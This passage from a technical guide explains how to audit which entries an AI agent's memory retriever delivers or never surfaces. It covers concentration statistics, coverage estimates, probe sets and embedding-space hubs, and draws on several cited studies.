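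Some unevenness would arise even if the agent had no preferences, so Song and Cai first had it walk at random on six types of graph. In worlds of 100 states, the most accessed 10% of states received 27% to 50% of accesses, with a Gini of 0.40 to 0.61. In worlds of 1,000 states, their share was 79% to 80% and the Gini was 0.79 to 0.82. A random walk can therefore produce more concentration than the ten-entry example. Part of the increase with size may come from having fewer visits per state, if the walks didn't lengthen in proportion to the graphs.

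They then kept the random walk and changed how the agent retrieved. With retrieval switched off, the Gini was 0.29 to 0.35 across five graph types. With retrieval that takes account of the agent's current state and favours frequently used memories, it was 0.44 to 0.63. The widest gap appeared on the scale-free graph, in which a few states have very many links:

| Retrieval on the scale-free graph | Gini | Max/median ratio |
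|---|---|---|
| None | 0.350 | 5.25 |
| Recent memories | 0.584 | 17.25 |
| Even choice among memories that match the state | 0.595 | 17.00 |
| Frequently used memories that match the state | 0.633 | 38.00 |

Most of the increase in the Gini came from having retrieval at all, since choosing memories evenly already produced 94% of the highest value. Favouring frequently used memories added little to the Gini but more than doubled the max/median ratio, so an auditor who tracked only the Gini could easily have missed this effect. Each figure in the table comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise.

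In the next experiment, a language model chose the moves, and Song and Cai tested whether the counts had a heavy tail, meaning that extreme counts are far commoner than a bell curve would allow. The best-known heavy-tailed shape is the power law, under which the fraction of states with at least $x$ visits shrinks as a fixed power of $x$:

$$P(X \ge x) \propto x^{-(\alpha - 1)}$$

Under a power law with an exponent $\alpha$ of 2.35, about 39% as many states reach 200 visits as reach 100. A truncated power law matches this pattern up to a point, then falls faster. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the counts form a bell curve, can look much the same in limited data.

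Song and Cai fitted a truncated power law to the busiest states, keeping only fits that covered at least 100 states. They then tested each fit with a bootstrap, which draws artificial data sets from the fitted curve and measures how often they fit the curve worse than the real counts do. That proportion is the p-value, and a graph passed if it was 0.10 or more.

| Graph type | Exponent | p-value | Truncated power law against log-normal | Passed |
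|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | 2.35 | 0.57 | 3.22 | Yes |
| Modular (states in clusters) | 2.03 | 0.96 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Exponential (well-linked states increasingly rare) | 2.98 | 0.36 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Uniform (similar numbers of links) | 2.91 | 0.06 | 1.69 | No |

Positive values in the fourth column favour the truncated power law, most clearly on the scale-free graph. Even there, the p-value varied across three runs (0.57, 0.27 and 0.08), and the last fell just short of the threshold. As Song and Cai acknowledge, a pass means only that the data don't rule out the curve. In the random walks, none of the 54 combinations of graph and size passed the test for a pure power law, but that test is stricter because the truncated version has an extra parameter to adjust.

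The busiest 10% of entries, by contrast, received a larger share of accesses in the random walk (47.7%) than under the language model (43.8%). The shape of the tail describes how the largest counts compare with one another, so the model's counts could have a heavier tail even though the busiest 10% as a whole received slightly less. A large top-10% share is therefore not enough to show that the model prefers certain entries, since the random walk produced an even larger one.

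These numbers transfer poorly to a store of text entries. The tail audit counts visits to states, and an agent can pass through a room 40 times without the host ever delivering a note about it. In the retrieval comparison, the Gini was still about 0.3 with retrieval switched off, when there were no retrieved memories to count, so the counts must include something else. The controls are more useful to an auditor because they show how much concentration can arise without a language model making any choices.

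### Memories in teams of agents

Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, counted how often each memory was put in an agent's input, which is much closer to counting deliveries. They call each such event an injection. They studied teams of language-model agents in which each role, such as a critic, has its own memories, written as short behavioural rules. They ran three team designs on four sets of tasks: two of factual questions, one of programming problems and one of planning puzzles. In the twelve resulting settings, the most-used 10% of memories received between 21.1% and 62.0% of all injections, compared with the 10% they would have received under an even spread.

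The range is wide, and each setting had only one run. The stores also differed enormously, from 44 memories to 5,632, and the share of memories that the system ever injected ranged from 40% to 97%. Several features of the design affect the figures too:

- Each role receives at most one memory per task, and the search runs once per task and role. A memory that stays in view for 20 model calls still counts as one injection, so a count per model call could look quite different.
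- The stores grew as the teams worked, so a memory from the tenth task had many more chances than one from the last. This may matter less than it seems, because the system tended to use memories while they were fresh. The median age at injection was between 4% and 16% of the length of the run.
- The final stores include memories that the system had retired after they proved harmful or useless, and these made up between 11% and 67% of the total. A retired memory can't gain any more injections but still counts as one of the 100%.

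An auditor of a live system can correct for differences in how often entries were eligible by dividing each entry's deliveries by the number of steps at which it was eligible. An entry with 10 deliveries in 20 eligible steps then ranks above one with 40 in 400.

Hao and colleagues also compared groups of memories. When a memory lowers the team's score, the system may rewrite it, and these rewritten memories made up a larger share of injections than of the store in all twelve settings. In the most extreme case, they made up 5.8% of the store and 25.3% of injections. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an over-representation ratio of about 4.4. An auditor can compute the same ratio for any group, such as all entries from one user or all entries about speed. The ratio does not show whether rewriting caused the extra injections, because the count includes injections from before the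 rewriting, and a memory that the system uses often has more chances to fail and be rewritten. Hao and colleagues note that none of these figures shows whether the memories helped.

### What to compare the figures with

Concentration is often desirable. Azzopardi and Vinay give the example of a search engine that returns some pages unusually often. If those pages are the front pages of websites, users probably want them, but if they are spam pages stuffed with popular words, the system needs fixing. On the build server, the entry "ask before deleting files" should make up a large share of deliveries if the agent spends most of its time deleting files. A retriever that delivered every entry equally often would have a Gini of 0, but its results would not depend on the query.

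In *Improving Content Retrievability in Search with Controllable Query Generation*, Penha, Palumbo and colleagues (2023) studied search for music, podcasts and books at Spotify. They note that less concentrated search isn't necessarily better, although earlier studies found that lower concentration correlated with better search. So a high Gini coefficient is a reason to investigate, especially if the system is also performing badly.

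Song and Cai report a case where evenness did harm. Their controller gives higher-ranked memories more of the prompt and compresses the rest into a summary. When they divided the prompt evenly across ranks at nearly the same total length, the error rate on the less-visited half of the states rose from 0.805 to 0.861, though one might expect an even split to help those states. The parallel is loose because the experiment concerned space within one prompt, not deliveries over weeks.

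The simplest baseline is random retrieval. At each logged step, a script picks k eligible entries at random, and it then computes the Gini of the total counts. For ten entries, 50 steps and k set to 2, the Gini averages about 0.15, far below the 0.636 in the example. This baseline accounts for the size of the store, the length of the period and the different ages of the entries. But any retriever that responds to queries will differ from chance, so the baseline only shows how much unevenness chance does not explain.

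Users may account for much of the rest. Sinha and colleagues ran five sets of queries through the same ranking method, four of them artificial and one from a 2006 log of real AOL searches. On a collection of about 528,000 news articles, the Gini ranged from 0.31 to 0.60 depending only on the queries. The real queries gave the highest Gini there and on the two other collections, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to people mostly searching for something specific they already had in mind. The scores of individual news articles under the real queries also barely agreed with their scores under each artificial set, with a correlation of at most 0.21.

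An agent's Gini could therefore double because its users changed jobs, even if the store and the retriever stayed the same. Jahani and colleagues show how to separate the effect of users' queries from that of the search engine. They collected three years of Google searches that had returned documents from an Australian policy library, and found a Gini of 0.79 when they counted only the top 20 results. They then ran the same real queries, along with artificial two-word queries, through BM25, a standard keyword method. BM25 gave more unequal results for the real queries than for the artificial ones, so the users had contributed to the inequality. Google gave more unequal results than BM25 for the same real queries, so the search engine had contributed too.

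An auditor can copy this design by replaying the agent's logged queries through a plain keyword search over the same store. If the keyword search returns the same few entries about as often as the agent's retriever does, the most likely explanation is that users keep asking about the same things. If its results are spread much more evenly, the retriever is worth examining. Keyword search has its own biases, so the comparison can suggest a cause but doesn't prove it.

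The Gini coefficient can differ between two periods because the cutoff or the number of steps changed. Jahani and colleagues found that the coefficient fell as they raised the cutoff, so a team that changes k from 5 to 10 should expect a lower value for that reason alone. They also cite earlier advice to keep the ratio of documents to queries constant when comparing collections. For an agent, the equivalent is a similar number of deliveries per eligible entry. If one month has twice as many steps as another and the store hasn't grown, the auditor can randomly sample half the steps from the busier month before computing the coefficients.

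When an entry still stands out, the auditor can next read the queries that retrieved it. If a note about build folders was retrieved forty times and all forty queries were about disk space, the count is unremarkable. If half the queries were about email, relevance doesn't explain the count, and the auditor should suspect a quirk of the embeddings (a hub) or a feedback loop.

### Pinned entries, repeats and copies

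Pinned entries, such as a user profile that the host always includes, dominate by design, and mixing them with retrieved entries distorts the statistics unpredictably. If the ten-entry example gains a pinned profile, the total rises from 100 deliveries to 150. The share of the busiest retrieved entry drops from 40% to 27%, and the Gini moves from 0.636 to 0.628, although the search results are unchanged. It is better to compute concentration only over entries that need to be selected by a search to be included. Pinned entries should still be in the report, because the model reads them more often than any others, but in a separate list that gives the fraction of steps at which each was present. A pinned entry that a search also returns should count as one delivery for that step, with both routes in the log.

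When text stays in the input, an auditor should compute the shares from both deliveries and injection spans, because the two can rank entries differently. For example, one entry might be retrieved in the first search of a 30-step task and stay in the input until the end, while another is retrieved in ten separate tasks and stays for one step each time. The first entry has 30 deliveries in one span and the second has 10 deliveries in 10 spans, so the first ranks higher by deliveries and the second by spans. More than $k$ entries can also be present at one step, so the upper limit on the Gini becomes $1 - \bar{m}/N$, where $\bar{m}$ is the average number of entries present per step.

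Because a single long task can inflate a delivery count, it also helps to report how many sessions each entry appeared in.

Near-duplicate entries make all of these statistics understate dominance. Suppose the agent has saved its most retrieved note four times in slightly different words, and the retriever returns one version at a time, so that each gets 10 of the 40 deliveries. The highest retrieval share in the store falls from 40% to 25%, and the Gini falls from 0.636 to 0.474, although the model still receives the same advice 40 times in 50 steps. An auditor should therefore group near-identical entries, perhaps by embedding similarity, and recompute the shares for the groups. When two versions of a note arrive in the same step, the group should count only once, or its dominance will be overstated.

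## Finding entries that never surface

The statistics for dominant entries say little about the entries at the other end, which never reach the model at all. An auditor measures these with coverage, which for a stated period is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{eligible entries with } c_i \ge 1}{\text{all eligible entries}}$$

In the ten-entry store from the last section, seven entries were delivered at least once, so coverage was 70%. This figure is easy to misread because an entry can go undelivered for several reasons, most of them harmless.

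### What belongs in the denominator

An entry belongs in the denominator of coverage if, at some step in the period, it existed and no filter excluded it, even if someone later deleted or archived it. Suppose 200 of 500 entries reached the model, so coverage is 40%. If a clean-up job then archives 225 of the 300 entries that didn't reach it, and the auditor counts only the entries that remain, coverage rises to 200/275, or 73%, although the model has received nothing new. Pinned entries should be left out of the calculation, as they are for the Gini coefficient.

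Entries also differ in how many chances they had to surface. An entry that the agent wrote on Friday afternoon may have been eligible at 12 steps, and one from January at 4,000. If neither reached the model, only the January case is informative. An auditor should therefore list each entry that never surfaced with its number of eligible steps, $n_i$, and group very new entries separately.

Coverage counts an entry as delivered even if it was clipped every time and its last, most important words never reached the model. A second coverage figure that counts only full exposures is worth computing for rules and warnings.

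### How many entries chance alone would miss

Suppose a store holds 500 entries, k is 5, and the retriever picks entries at random. Each entry then has a 1% chance of delivery at each step and a 99% chance of missing out. The chance that it misses out at every one of $n$ steps is

$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^n$$

If each of 500 entries has a 1% chance of being retrieved at each step, the chance that a given entry is never retrieved in 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. About 183 entries would therefore never reach the model, even though the retriever treats all 500 alike.

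| Steps | Share of entries undelivered | Entries out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 183 |
| 200 | 13% | 67 |
| 400 | 1.8% | 9 |
| 620 | 0.2% | 1 |

These figures assume a fresh random draw at every step. If the results of each search stay in the input for 20 steps, 100 steps contain only five searches. Those searches can retrieve at most 25 different entries, so at least 95% of the store is never retrieved in that time.

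In a live system, entries are added and removed, so the formula no longer applies to the whole store. The script that picks eligible entries at random to compute a baseline for the Gini coefficient can also compute one for coverage. Actual coverage will usually be lower than this baseline, because a retriever that responds to queries favors entries related to what users ask about. A shortfall is therefore not by itself a sign of a fault. If coverage is close to the baseline, the entries that have never been delivered may just need more time.

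### An upper limit for a silent entry

Zero deliveries in the log doesn't mean that an entry has zero chance of delivery. Let $p$ be its chance at each step. If the steps are independent, it misses out $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

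Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends it for trials of more than 30 patients in which none suffered a particular harm. It also advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harms, and an auditor has to ask the same about gaps in the log.

If "ask before deleting files" goes undelivered for 1,000 eligible steps, its chance of being delivered at each step is at most about 0.3%. That still allows for around 30 deliveries in a month with 10,000 steps. The limit is an average over all steps, most of which had nothing to do with deleting files. A better calculation uses only the steps where the rule applied. If the agent handled 120 deletion requests without receiving the rule, the upper limit per request is 3/120, or 2.5%, which is strong evidence that the retriever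 misses the rule when it matters. With only ten deletion requests, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26%, and the auditor can't conclude much.

The rule of three applies to an entry that the auditor chose before looking at the log. If the auditor picks out the silent entries afterwards, some will be silent by luck. Suppose each of 500 entries has a 1% chance of surfacing at each step. After 310 steps, about 22 will still be silent. The rule of three puts their chance at no more than 0.97%, which is too low for all 22. Using 9/n instead of 3/n gives limits that hold for all 500 entries at once, with 95% confidence.

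Dependence between steps is a bigger problem. Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues (2017), in *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*, had a similar problem when 2,424 children received 10,249 dental treatments and none had a bad reaction. Four treatments of the same child are weaker evidence than single treatments of four children, because a child who tolerates the first will probably tolerate the rest. With no reactions, they couldn't estimate this correlation, so they calculated the limit for assumed correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.

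An auditor can do the same with sessions in place of children. The standard correction divides the number of steps by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of steps per session and $\rho$ is the correlation between steps in the same session. For 1,000 steps in 40 sessions of 25, the upper limit is 0.3% if $\rho$ is 0, 3.9% if it is 0.5, and 7.5% if it is 1. Setting $\rho$ to 1 is the same as counting sessions instead of steps, which is a sensible choice if the auditor is unsure of $\rho$.

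Even that may be too generous, since a retriever doesn't select entries at random. If the same query arrives in 40 sessions and neither the store nor the settings change, a rule that ranks just below the cutoff will be left out all 40 times, and the auditor learns no more than from the first. The number of clearly different queries is often a more realistic value for $n$. Under top-k selection, an entry's chance of retrieval also depends on the other entries in the store, so a limit calculated from last month's log can be out of date after the agent has written 50 new notes.

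### How much is left to appear

The rule of three concerns one entry at a time. For the store as a whole, an auditor may want to know whether further logging would keep turning up entries that haven't been delivered before. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate for this kind of problem during their codebreaking work in the Second World War, and ecologists now use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* gives the chance that the next observation belongs to an unseen species as

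$$\hat{p}_0 = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations (deliveries, for an agent), and $f_1$ is the number of species (entries) seen exactly once. The estimate requires a random sample but no assumption about how common each species is.

*On species richness and rarefaction* shows that the chance of draw $n$ returning a new entry equals the expected number of entries seen exactly once in $n$ draws, divided by $n$. An entry with chance $p_i$ of being drawn makes its first appearance at draw $n$ with probability $p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, because it must miss the first $n-1$ draws and then come up. The chance that it comes up exactly once in $n$ draws is $n$ times as large, because the single appearance could be at any of the $n$ draws. Summing these probabilities over all entries gives the result.

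Suppose 300 of 500 entries have appeared in 1,000 deliveries, 60 of them exactly once. The estimate is 60/1,000, or 6%, so about three of the next 50 deliveries should be of entries the model hasn't received before, and more logging is worthwhile. If only two entries had appeared exactly once, the estimate would be 0.2%, and the 200 entries that hadn't appeared would probably stay that way for as long as users kept asking the same kinds of questions.

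Ecologists also use "coverage" for $1 - f_1/n$, which estimates the share of future deliveries that would go to entries already seen. This can be very different from the share of entries seen. In the ten-entry store, no entry has exactly one delivery, so the ecologists' coverage is 100%, although three of the ten entries have never reached the model. An entry that no query can retrieve has a $p_i$ of zero and doesn't affect the estimate.

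Good–Turing also works poorly when steps depend on each other. *Just Wing It* (2024) considers a process that has a great many possible states but usually stays in its current one. The Good–Turing estimate then stays low however long the process runs, even while most states remain unseen. The paper develops an estimator for such processes.

Agents produce data like this whenever the host repeats memory from step to step. Suppose 100 searches each bring in one new entry, which stays in the input for ten steps. The log then has 1,000 deliveries, and no entry was delivered exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of something new is zero, even though every search so far has brought in a new entry. If each ten-step stay is counted as one injection span instead, the log has 100 entries seen once each in 100 spans, and the estimate is 100%.

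Top-k selection causes a smaller problem, because the k entries in one step must all be different and often concern the same subject. *Distance-decay reveals contrasting effects of land-use types on arthropod community homogenisation* describes how Chao and colleagues extended Turing's idea to ecological surveys that record which species were present at each site. The method fits an agent's log reasonably well if each search is treated as a site and the k entries it returns as the species present. The searches must still be independent of one another, which they aren't when an agent searches five times during one task.

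### Not yet asked for, or out of reach

Both estimates describe only the queries that the agent happened to send. A note about restoring the tax database may never appear in the log because nobody has needed to restore the database, or because the retriever would miss the note even if it were needed. The auditor can't tell which from the log alone, so they have to send some queries of their own.

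A probe set is a fixed list of test queries, which the auditor runs against the store with the same retriever version, filters and k as the live agent. The agent doesn't need to be running. For each entry, the auditor computes the retrievability sum from the last section over the probes alone, with k as the cutoff. An entry with a sum of zero didn't come up for any probe, but some other query might still retrieve it, so "unreachable" always means unreachable by this probe set.

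Whether an entry ever surfaces depends on both the queries and the retriever. In a study of Spotify's search engine, Penha and colleagues counted a music track as retrievable if at least one of 100,000 real queries placed it in the top 100. When they trained the retriever on artificial queries instead of users' clicks, over 62,000 of the 682,000 tracks (9%) became retrievable. But recall, the share of relevant tracks that the search found in the top 100, fell from 0.366 to 0.333.

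In a second experiment, Penha and colleagues changed the queries. Most people had searched for a title or artist they already knew, so a program suggested broader queries, such as ones describing a genre or mood. In a simulation where users accepted every suggestion, about 78,000 more tracks (11%) became retrievable, which suggests that these tracks hadn't been retrieved before partly because of what people searched for. The suggestions didn't have this effect on a retriever trained on clicks alone, so the queries weren't the only obstacle for that system. An agent with k set to 5 would probably leave more entries with zero retrievals, because its cutoff is far stricter than 100.

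Probes that a program builds from common words in the store are a poor substitute for real requests. When Sinha and colleagues compared query sets, the closest match to real searches came from phrases with the grammar of a typical query, such as an adjective followed by a noun. Even then, the correlation between documents' scores was only about 0.31 on both web pages and Wikipedia. If an agent has a log, its past queries are a better starting point, although they don't cover situations that haven't come up yet.

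Using the same probe queries for every entry also gives credit for irrelevant results. If a note about email settings comes up for a query about disk space, its sum rises. In *Findability*, Sinha, Mall and Roy (2023) avoid this by testing each document only with queries it should answer. They generated up to 50 such queries per document from its own words. For each query, the document scored 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, down to rank 100, and they averaged these scores. This measure had almost no correlation with retrievability on three collections (between −0.13 and 0.04), so a document that a search engine returns often may still be hard to find when someone wants it.

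Findability is the better model for auditing individual entries. For an agent, the score can simply be the fraction of an entry's own probes that place it in the top k. But probes made from the entry's own words are too easy, as the direct questions in Li and colleagues' cat-and-lily benchmark were. The probes for an entry should therefore range from its exact text to requests that share no words with it:

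| Probe for "Ask before deleting files" | Likely problem if the entry doesn't come up |
|---|---|
| "Ask before deleting files" | The search index lacks the entry, or a filter, a copy or a recency score keeps it out |
| "What should you do before deleting files?" | Other entries with similar wording take the places |
| "Delete last year's build folders" | Entries about build folders match the request better |
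| "Free up some space on the build server" | The retriever doesn't connect the request with deletion |

The first probe mainly checks for technical faults. Under plain cosine similarity, a text compared with itself scores 1, the maximum, so if an entry doesn't come up for its own text, the cause is usually something other than similarity. Some embedding models treat queries and entries differently, which lowers the score. If an entry passes all four probes but has no deliveries in the log, most likely nobody has asked for it yet. An entry that passes the first probe and fails the other three may be an anti-hub, which is not close to any ordinary query, or other entries may rank above it.

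Probing every entry is practical, since five probes for each of the 205 eligible entries on the build server make 1,025 searches, with no calls to the agent's model. Some retrievers rank entries higher if they have returned them before, so probing would change the rankings it is meant to measure. To prevent this, the auditor should use a copy of the store or switch off usage tracking. The probes don't test whether the host would cut the text afterwards, or whether the agent would search in the first place.

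### Silent memories in NVIDIA's game-playing agents

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents Native Python Object-Oriented Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) reports unusually detailed counts of what a memory system returned. The study ran 25 agents, each playing a different game from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar grid games whose rules the player has to work out. Each agent had its own store, which held between 23 and 255 memories by the end, with a median of 129. The agents and a background process that tidies the stores wrote 3,262 memories in all.

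Before each turn, the host built a query from recent events and injected matching memories into the model's context, on average 4.1 at a time. The agent could also search memory with its own tools. Only 632 of the 3,262 memories (19%) were ever injected automatically. They were injected 12,654 times in total, an average of 20 times each.

Chance doesn't explain why 81% of the memories were never injected. Injections averaged 3.9 per memory, so if the host had picked at random from memories that were all present from the first turn, it would have missed only about 2% of them. The stores grew during play, which gave later memories fewer chances, and with steady growth the figure would be about 20%. Both estimates are rough and treat all games alike. Some of the difference probably comes from archiving, since a decay process had archived 45% of the memories by the end and Furgale and colleagues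 don't adjust for how long each memory was available.

Agents may have read some of the 81% of memories that were never injected, because they also searched memory deliberately. Those searches returned memories 27,115 times, more than twice as often as injection, and 99% of them found something. Furgale and colleagues don't say how many different memories the searches returned, but their counts set some limits. The 702 memories of the type "reflection" came up 171 times by injection and 369 times by search, so at least 162 of them never came up. Coverage across both channels was therefore between 19% and 95%.

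The two channels also favoured different kinds of memory:

| Type | Share of memories | Mean importance (0–10) | Share of injections | Share of deliberate reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 65% | 6.7 | 72% | 82% |
| Episodes | 10% | 6.7 | 24% | 13% |
| Skills | 3% | 8.3 | 2% | 4% |
| Reflections | 22% | 3.9 | 1% | 1% |
| To-do items | 1% | 6.7 | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Automatic injection tended to supply accounts of recent attempts at a level, while the agents mostly searched for facts. An auditor who logged only injections or only searches would get a distorted picture of what the agents relied on.

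Memories rated more important came up more often, both through injection and through the agents' own searches. An agent rates a memory with a word on a scale from "critical" to "trivial", and the system converts the word into a number. The mean was 6.1 for memories as written, 7.2 for injected ones and 7.5 for those the agents searched for, counting a memory each time it came up. Memories rated "high" made up 61% of the store, 87% of injections and 91% of deliberate reads. This is partly by design, because the ranking formula includes importance alongside relevance and recency. A memory that the agent underrates when writing it is therefore less likely to surface through either channel.

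Even the count of deliberate reads may overstate what the model saw, because these agents act by writing Python code and can store a tool's result in a variable without printing it. The counts measure what the memory system returned, which is an upper limit on what reached the model.

The memory was still useful despite its low coverage. In a separate comparison on the same 25 games, agents scored 50.2% with this memory system and 38.4% when plain text files replaced it. Most of what an agent writes down in a game, such as a failed attempt at a level it has since completed, will never be needed again.

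### The silent entries that matter to an overseer

The same is true of most stores, so a long list of silent entries isn't much use to an overseer. Nor is 100% coverage a sensible target, because the retriever could only reach it by delivering notes about finished projects to an agent busy with something else. What matters is whether an entry was absent when it should have changed the agent's behaviour, and a few kinds of entry deserve a check of their own:

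- Prohibitions and conditions, such as "ask before deleting files". The agent may need them only once a month, but a single miss can be costly.
- Corrections, such as "the backup server has a new address". If the correction stays silent while the old address still comes up, the agent acts on information that the user has already put right.
- Standing instructions from the user, such as "run the full test suite before every release". The user gave these once and reasonably expects not to have to repeat them.

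Furgale and colleagues' memory types don't separate corrections and prohibitions from other facts, so their counts can't show how often these entries go unread. To measure this, a developer has to label the entries when the agent writes them and record whether the text came from the user or the agent. The label shouldn't depend on the agent's importance rating, since a poor rating may be the reason an entry never surfaces.

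For the labelled entries, the auditor can put the log and the probes side by side. In this invented example from the build server, none of the four entries has ever reached the model:

| Entry | Eligible steps | Steps where it applied | Probes passed | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before deleting files | 4,000 | 120 | 2 of 10 | The retriever misses it when the agent needs it |
| The backup server has a new address | 4,000 | 0 | 9 of 10 | Nobody has asked for a backup yet |
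| Never send logs outside the company | 35 | 1 | 8 of 10 | Too new to judge |
| Restart the database only after 8 pm | 4,000 | 0 | 1 of 10 | Likely to fail on the first restart |

Coverage would count all four the same way. The last is the most useful to find, because the log contains no failure yet and the auditor can fix the problem before one happens.

The third column takes the most work to fill in. For some rules, the agent's tool calls are enough to tell when the rule applied. For example, the deletion rule applied at every step with a command that removes files. Tool calls aren't enough for a rule like "Be tactful with the finance team", so a person or another language model would have to judge each step and would make some errors.

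If a prohibition keeps failing its probes, the simplest remedy is to pin it, so that the host includes it at every step regardless of its ranking. Pinning takes up space in every input, so it suits a dozen rules better than 200. Even a pinned rule may not change what the agent does, and randomised delivery can help to test whether it has an effect.

Automatic forgetting needs particular care because a system that archives whatever the agent hasn't used lately will tend to archive rules that the retriever keeps missing. After that, even a perfect query can't retrieve them. The NVIDIA system exempts recent memories, open to-do items and certain protected types. Prohibitions and user instructions are obvious candidates for protection, and an auditor should check the archive for any that the system removed before they were protected.

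## Why retrieval is uneven

An entry can dominate retrieval or never be retrieved for several reasons, which need different repairs. Users may need some entries far more often than others. The embedding model may place an entry where it resembles almost every query. The ranking formula may favour entries that are new, highly rated or often read. Duplicates and outdated versions may displace the entry the agent needs. To tell these causes apart, an auditor can look for their traces in the log, then replay old queries on a copy of the store with one thing changed.

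### What users ask for

If users ask about disk space every day and about the tax database once a year, the notes on disk space will be retrieved far more often, however good the retriever is. Demand can also favour recent entries. *AgentIR* (Yuan, Zhang and Nazarian, 2026) measured this on LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. Each question comes with about 48 dated sessions, of which one or two contain the answer. When the sessions were ordered from newest to oldest, the median answer was 20% to 27% of the way down the list, or around the 10th to 13th session. If the answers were spread evenly, the median would be at 50%.

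These figures cover questions about time, questions about facts that had changed, and questions whose answers combine several sessions. Half of the answers lay further back than the median, so a retriever that searched only the newest quarter of the sessions would miss many of them. LongMemEval is an artificial test, so a working agent's needs may be more or less concentrated.

Uneven retrieval needs no repair when demand is the cause. An auditor can often tell whether it is by reading the queries and replaying them through a keyword search, as described earlier. The auditor can also measure the effect of repeated requests by counting each distinct query once. If 30 of an entry's 40 deliveries answer the same daily question and the other 10 each answer a different one, its count drops to 11.

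### Hubs in the embedding space

Some entries come up often because of where their embeddings lie. Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer (2019), in *scikit-hubness*, a paper on software for studying this effect, define a hub as an item that appears unusually often among the nearest neighbours of other items, and an anti-hub as one that never does. The usual measure is the k-occurrence, which for a point $x$ in a set of $n$ points is

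$$N_k(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{i,k}(x)$$

Here $p_{i,k}(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is among the k nearest neighbours of point $i$, and 0 otherwise. Every point has exactly k neighbours, so the average k-occurrence is always k. With k set to 5, a hub might appear in 200 lists and an anti-hub in none. Skewness summarises how lopsided the counts are:

$$S = \frac{\text{average of } (N_k - \mu)^3}{\sigma^3}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Cubing keeps the sign of each difference from the mean and magnifies the large ones, so a few very high counts make the skewness strongly positive. Symmetrical counts have a skewness of 0. The ten delivery counts from the build-server example, which run from 0 to 40, have a skewness of about 1.3.

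Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, showed that k-occurrences become considerably more skewed as the number of dimensions grows, in both artificial and real data. Others had already noticed the skew in particular applications, where it could have been a quirk of the data or models. In an earlier paper, *Nearest Neighbors in High-Dimensional Data*, the same researchers concluded that the skew is an inherent property of high-dimensional spaces under widely used assumptions.

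The reason is easiest to see with ordinary (Euclidean) distance. Let $c$ be the average of $m$ queries and $V$ their average squared distance from $c$. The average squared distance from the queries to an entry $x$ is then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert q_i - x \rVert^2 = V + \lVert x - c \rVert^2$$

$V$ is the same for every entry, so the entries nearest the centre are, on average, nearest to the queries. If $V$ is 1.0, an entry at a squared distance of 0.6 from the centre has an average squared distance of 1.6 from the queries, and one at 1.0 has an average of 2.0. In two or three dimensions, this advantage rarely determines which entry is retrieved, because a large store has other entries very close to almost any query. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, even the nearest entry is usually some distance from the query, and it is often one near the centre.

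Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* that points near the centre are neighbours of disproportionately many others. They also find that the area around the centre is nearly empty in real embeddings, under both Euclidean and cosine distance. The hubs in an ordinary store are therefore probably entries somewhat closer to the centre than most, not right at it. A long note that touches on servers, email and billing could plausibly be one, because its embedding mixes several directions.

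### Whether cosine similarity prevents hubs

Most agents rank by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. This removes length as a source of hubs (entries that many queries retrieve), but an entry's direction can still make it one. If every vector has length 1, the average cosine between an entry $x$ and the queries is $\bar{q} \cdot x$, where $\bar{q}$ is the average of the queries. For example, the queries (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) have an average of (0.8, 0). An entry at (1, 0), which points in the same direction as that average, scores 0.8 with both queries. It ranks above an entry at (0, 1) in both searches, since that entry scores 0.6 with one query and −0.6 with the other. If the queries pointed evenly in all directions, their average would be zero and no entry would have this advantage.

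Real embeddings don't point evenly in all directions. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* that neural networks tend to pack embeddings into a narrow region of the space. They studied text searches for images, videos and sounds, and describe hubs as a persistent problem in such systems. Their embeddings have length 1, so their similarity score is the cosine.

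*Down with the Hierarchy* (Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman, 2025) seems to report the opposite, with no dramatic skew under cosine distance even at 1,024 or 1,536 dimensions. But it measures how often an approximate search passes through each point on its way to the results, not how often the search returns that point. A search can pass through an entry often and rarely return it, or the reverse.

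Cosine similarity therefore doesn't rule out hubs, though it may weaken them. Their strength will depend on the embedding model and the queries. Text notes retrieved by text queries may also behave differently from images retrieved by captions, so an auditor should measure hubs in the store being audited.

### Finding and correcting hubs

In the log, a hub appears for largely unrelated queries, often with a middling score. To check whether an entry is a hub, the auditor can run a probe set and count how many queries return the entry. The set should have the same number of queries on each topic, so that popular topics don't skew the count. The auditor can then embed the store and the probes with a different model and repeat the count. An entry that is relevant to many of the queries should still rank near the top, whereas a hub will often rank lower. This test isn't conclusive, because two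 models trained on similar text may share some hubs.

If the hub is a note on many subjects, the simplest fix is to split it into several notes. For a store with many hubs, Feldbauer and colleagues' software offers general corrections. One of them, mutual proximity, treats two items as close only if each is close to the other relative to its distances from other items. The exact versions of these corrections compare every item with every other, so a store ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much work. With the approximate versions, the work grows in proportion to the size of the store.

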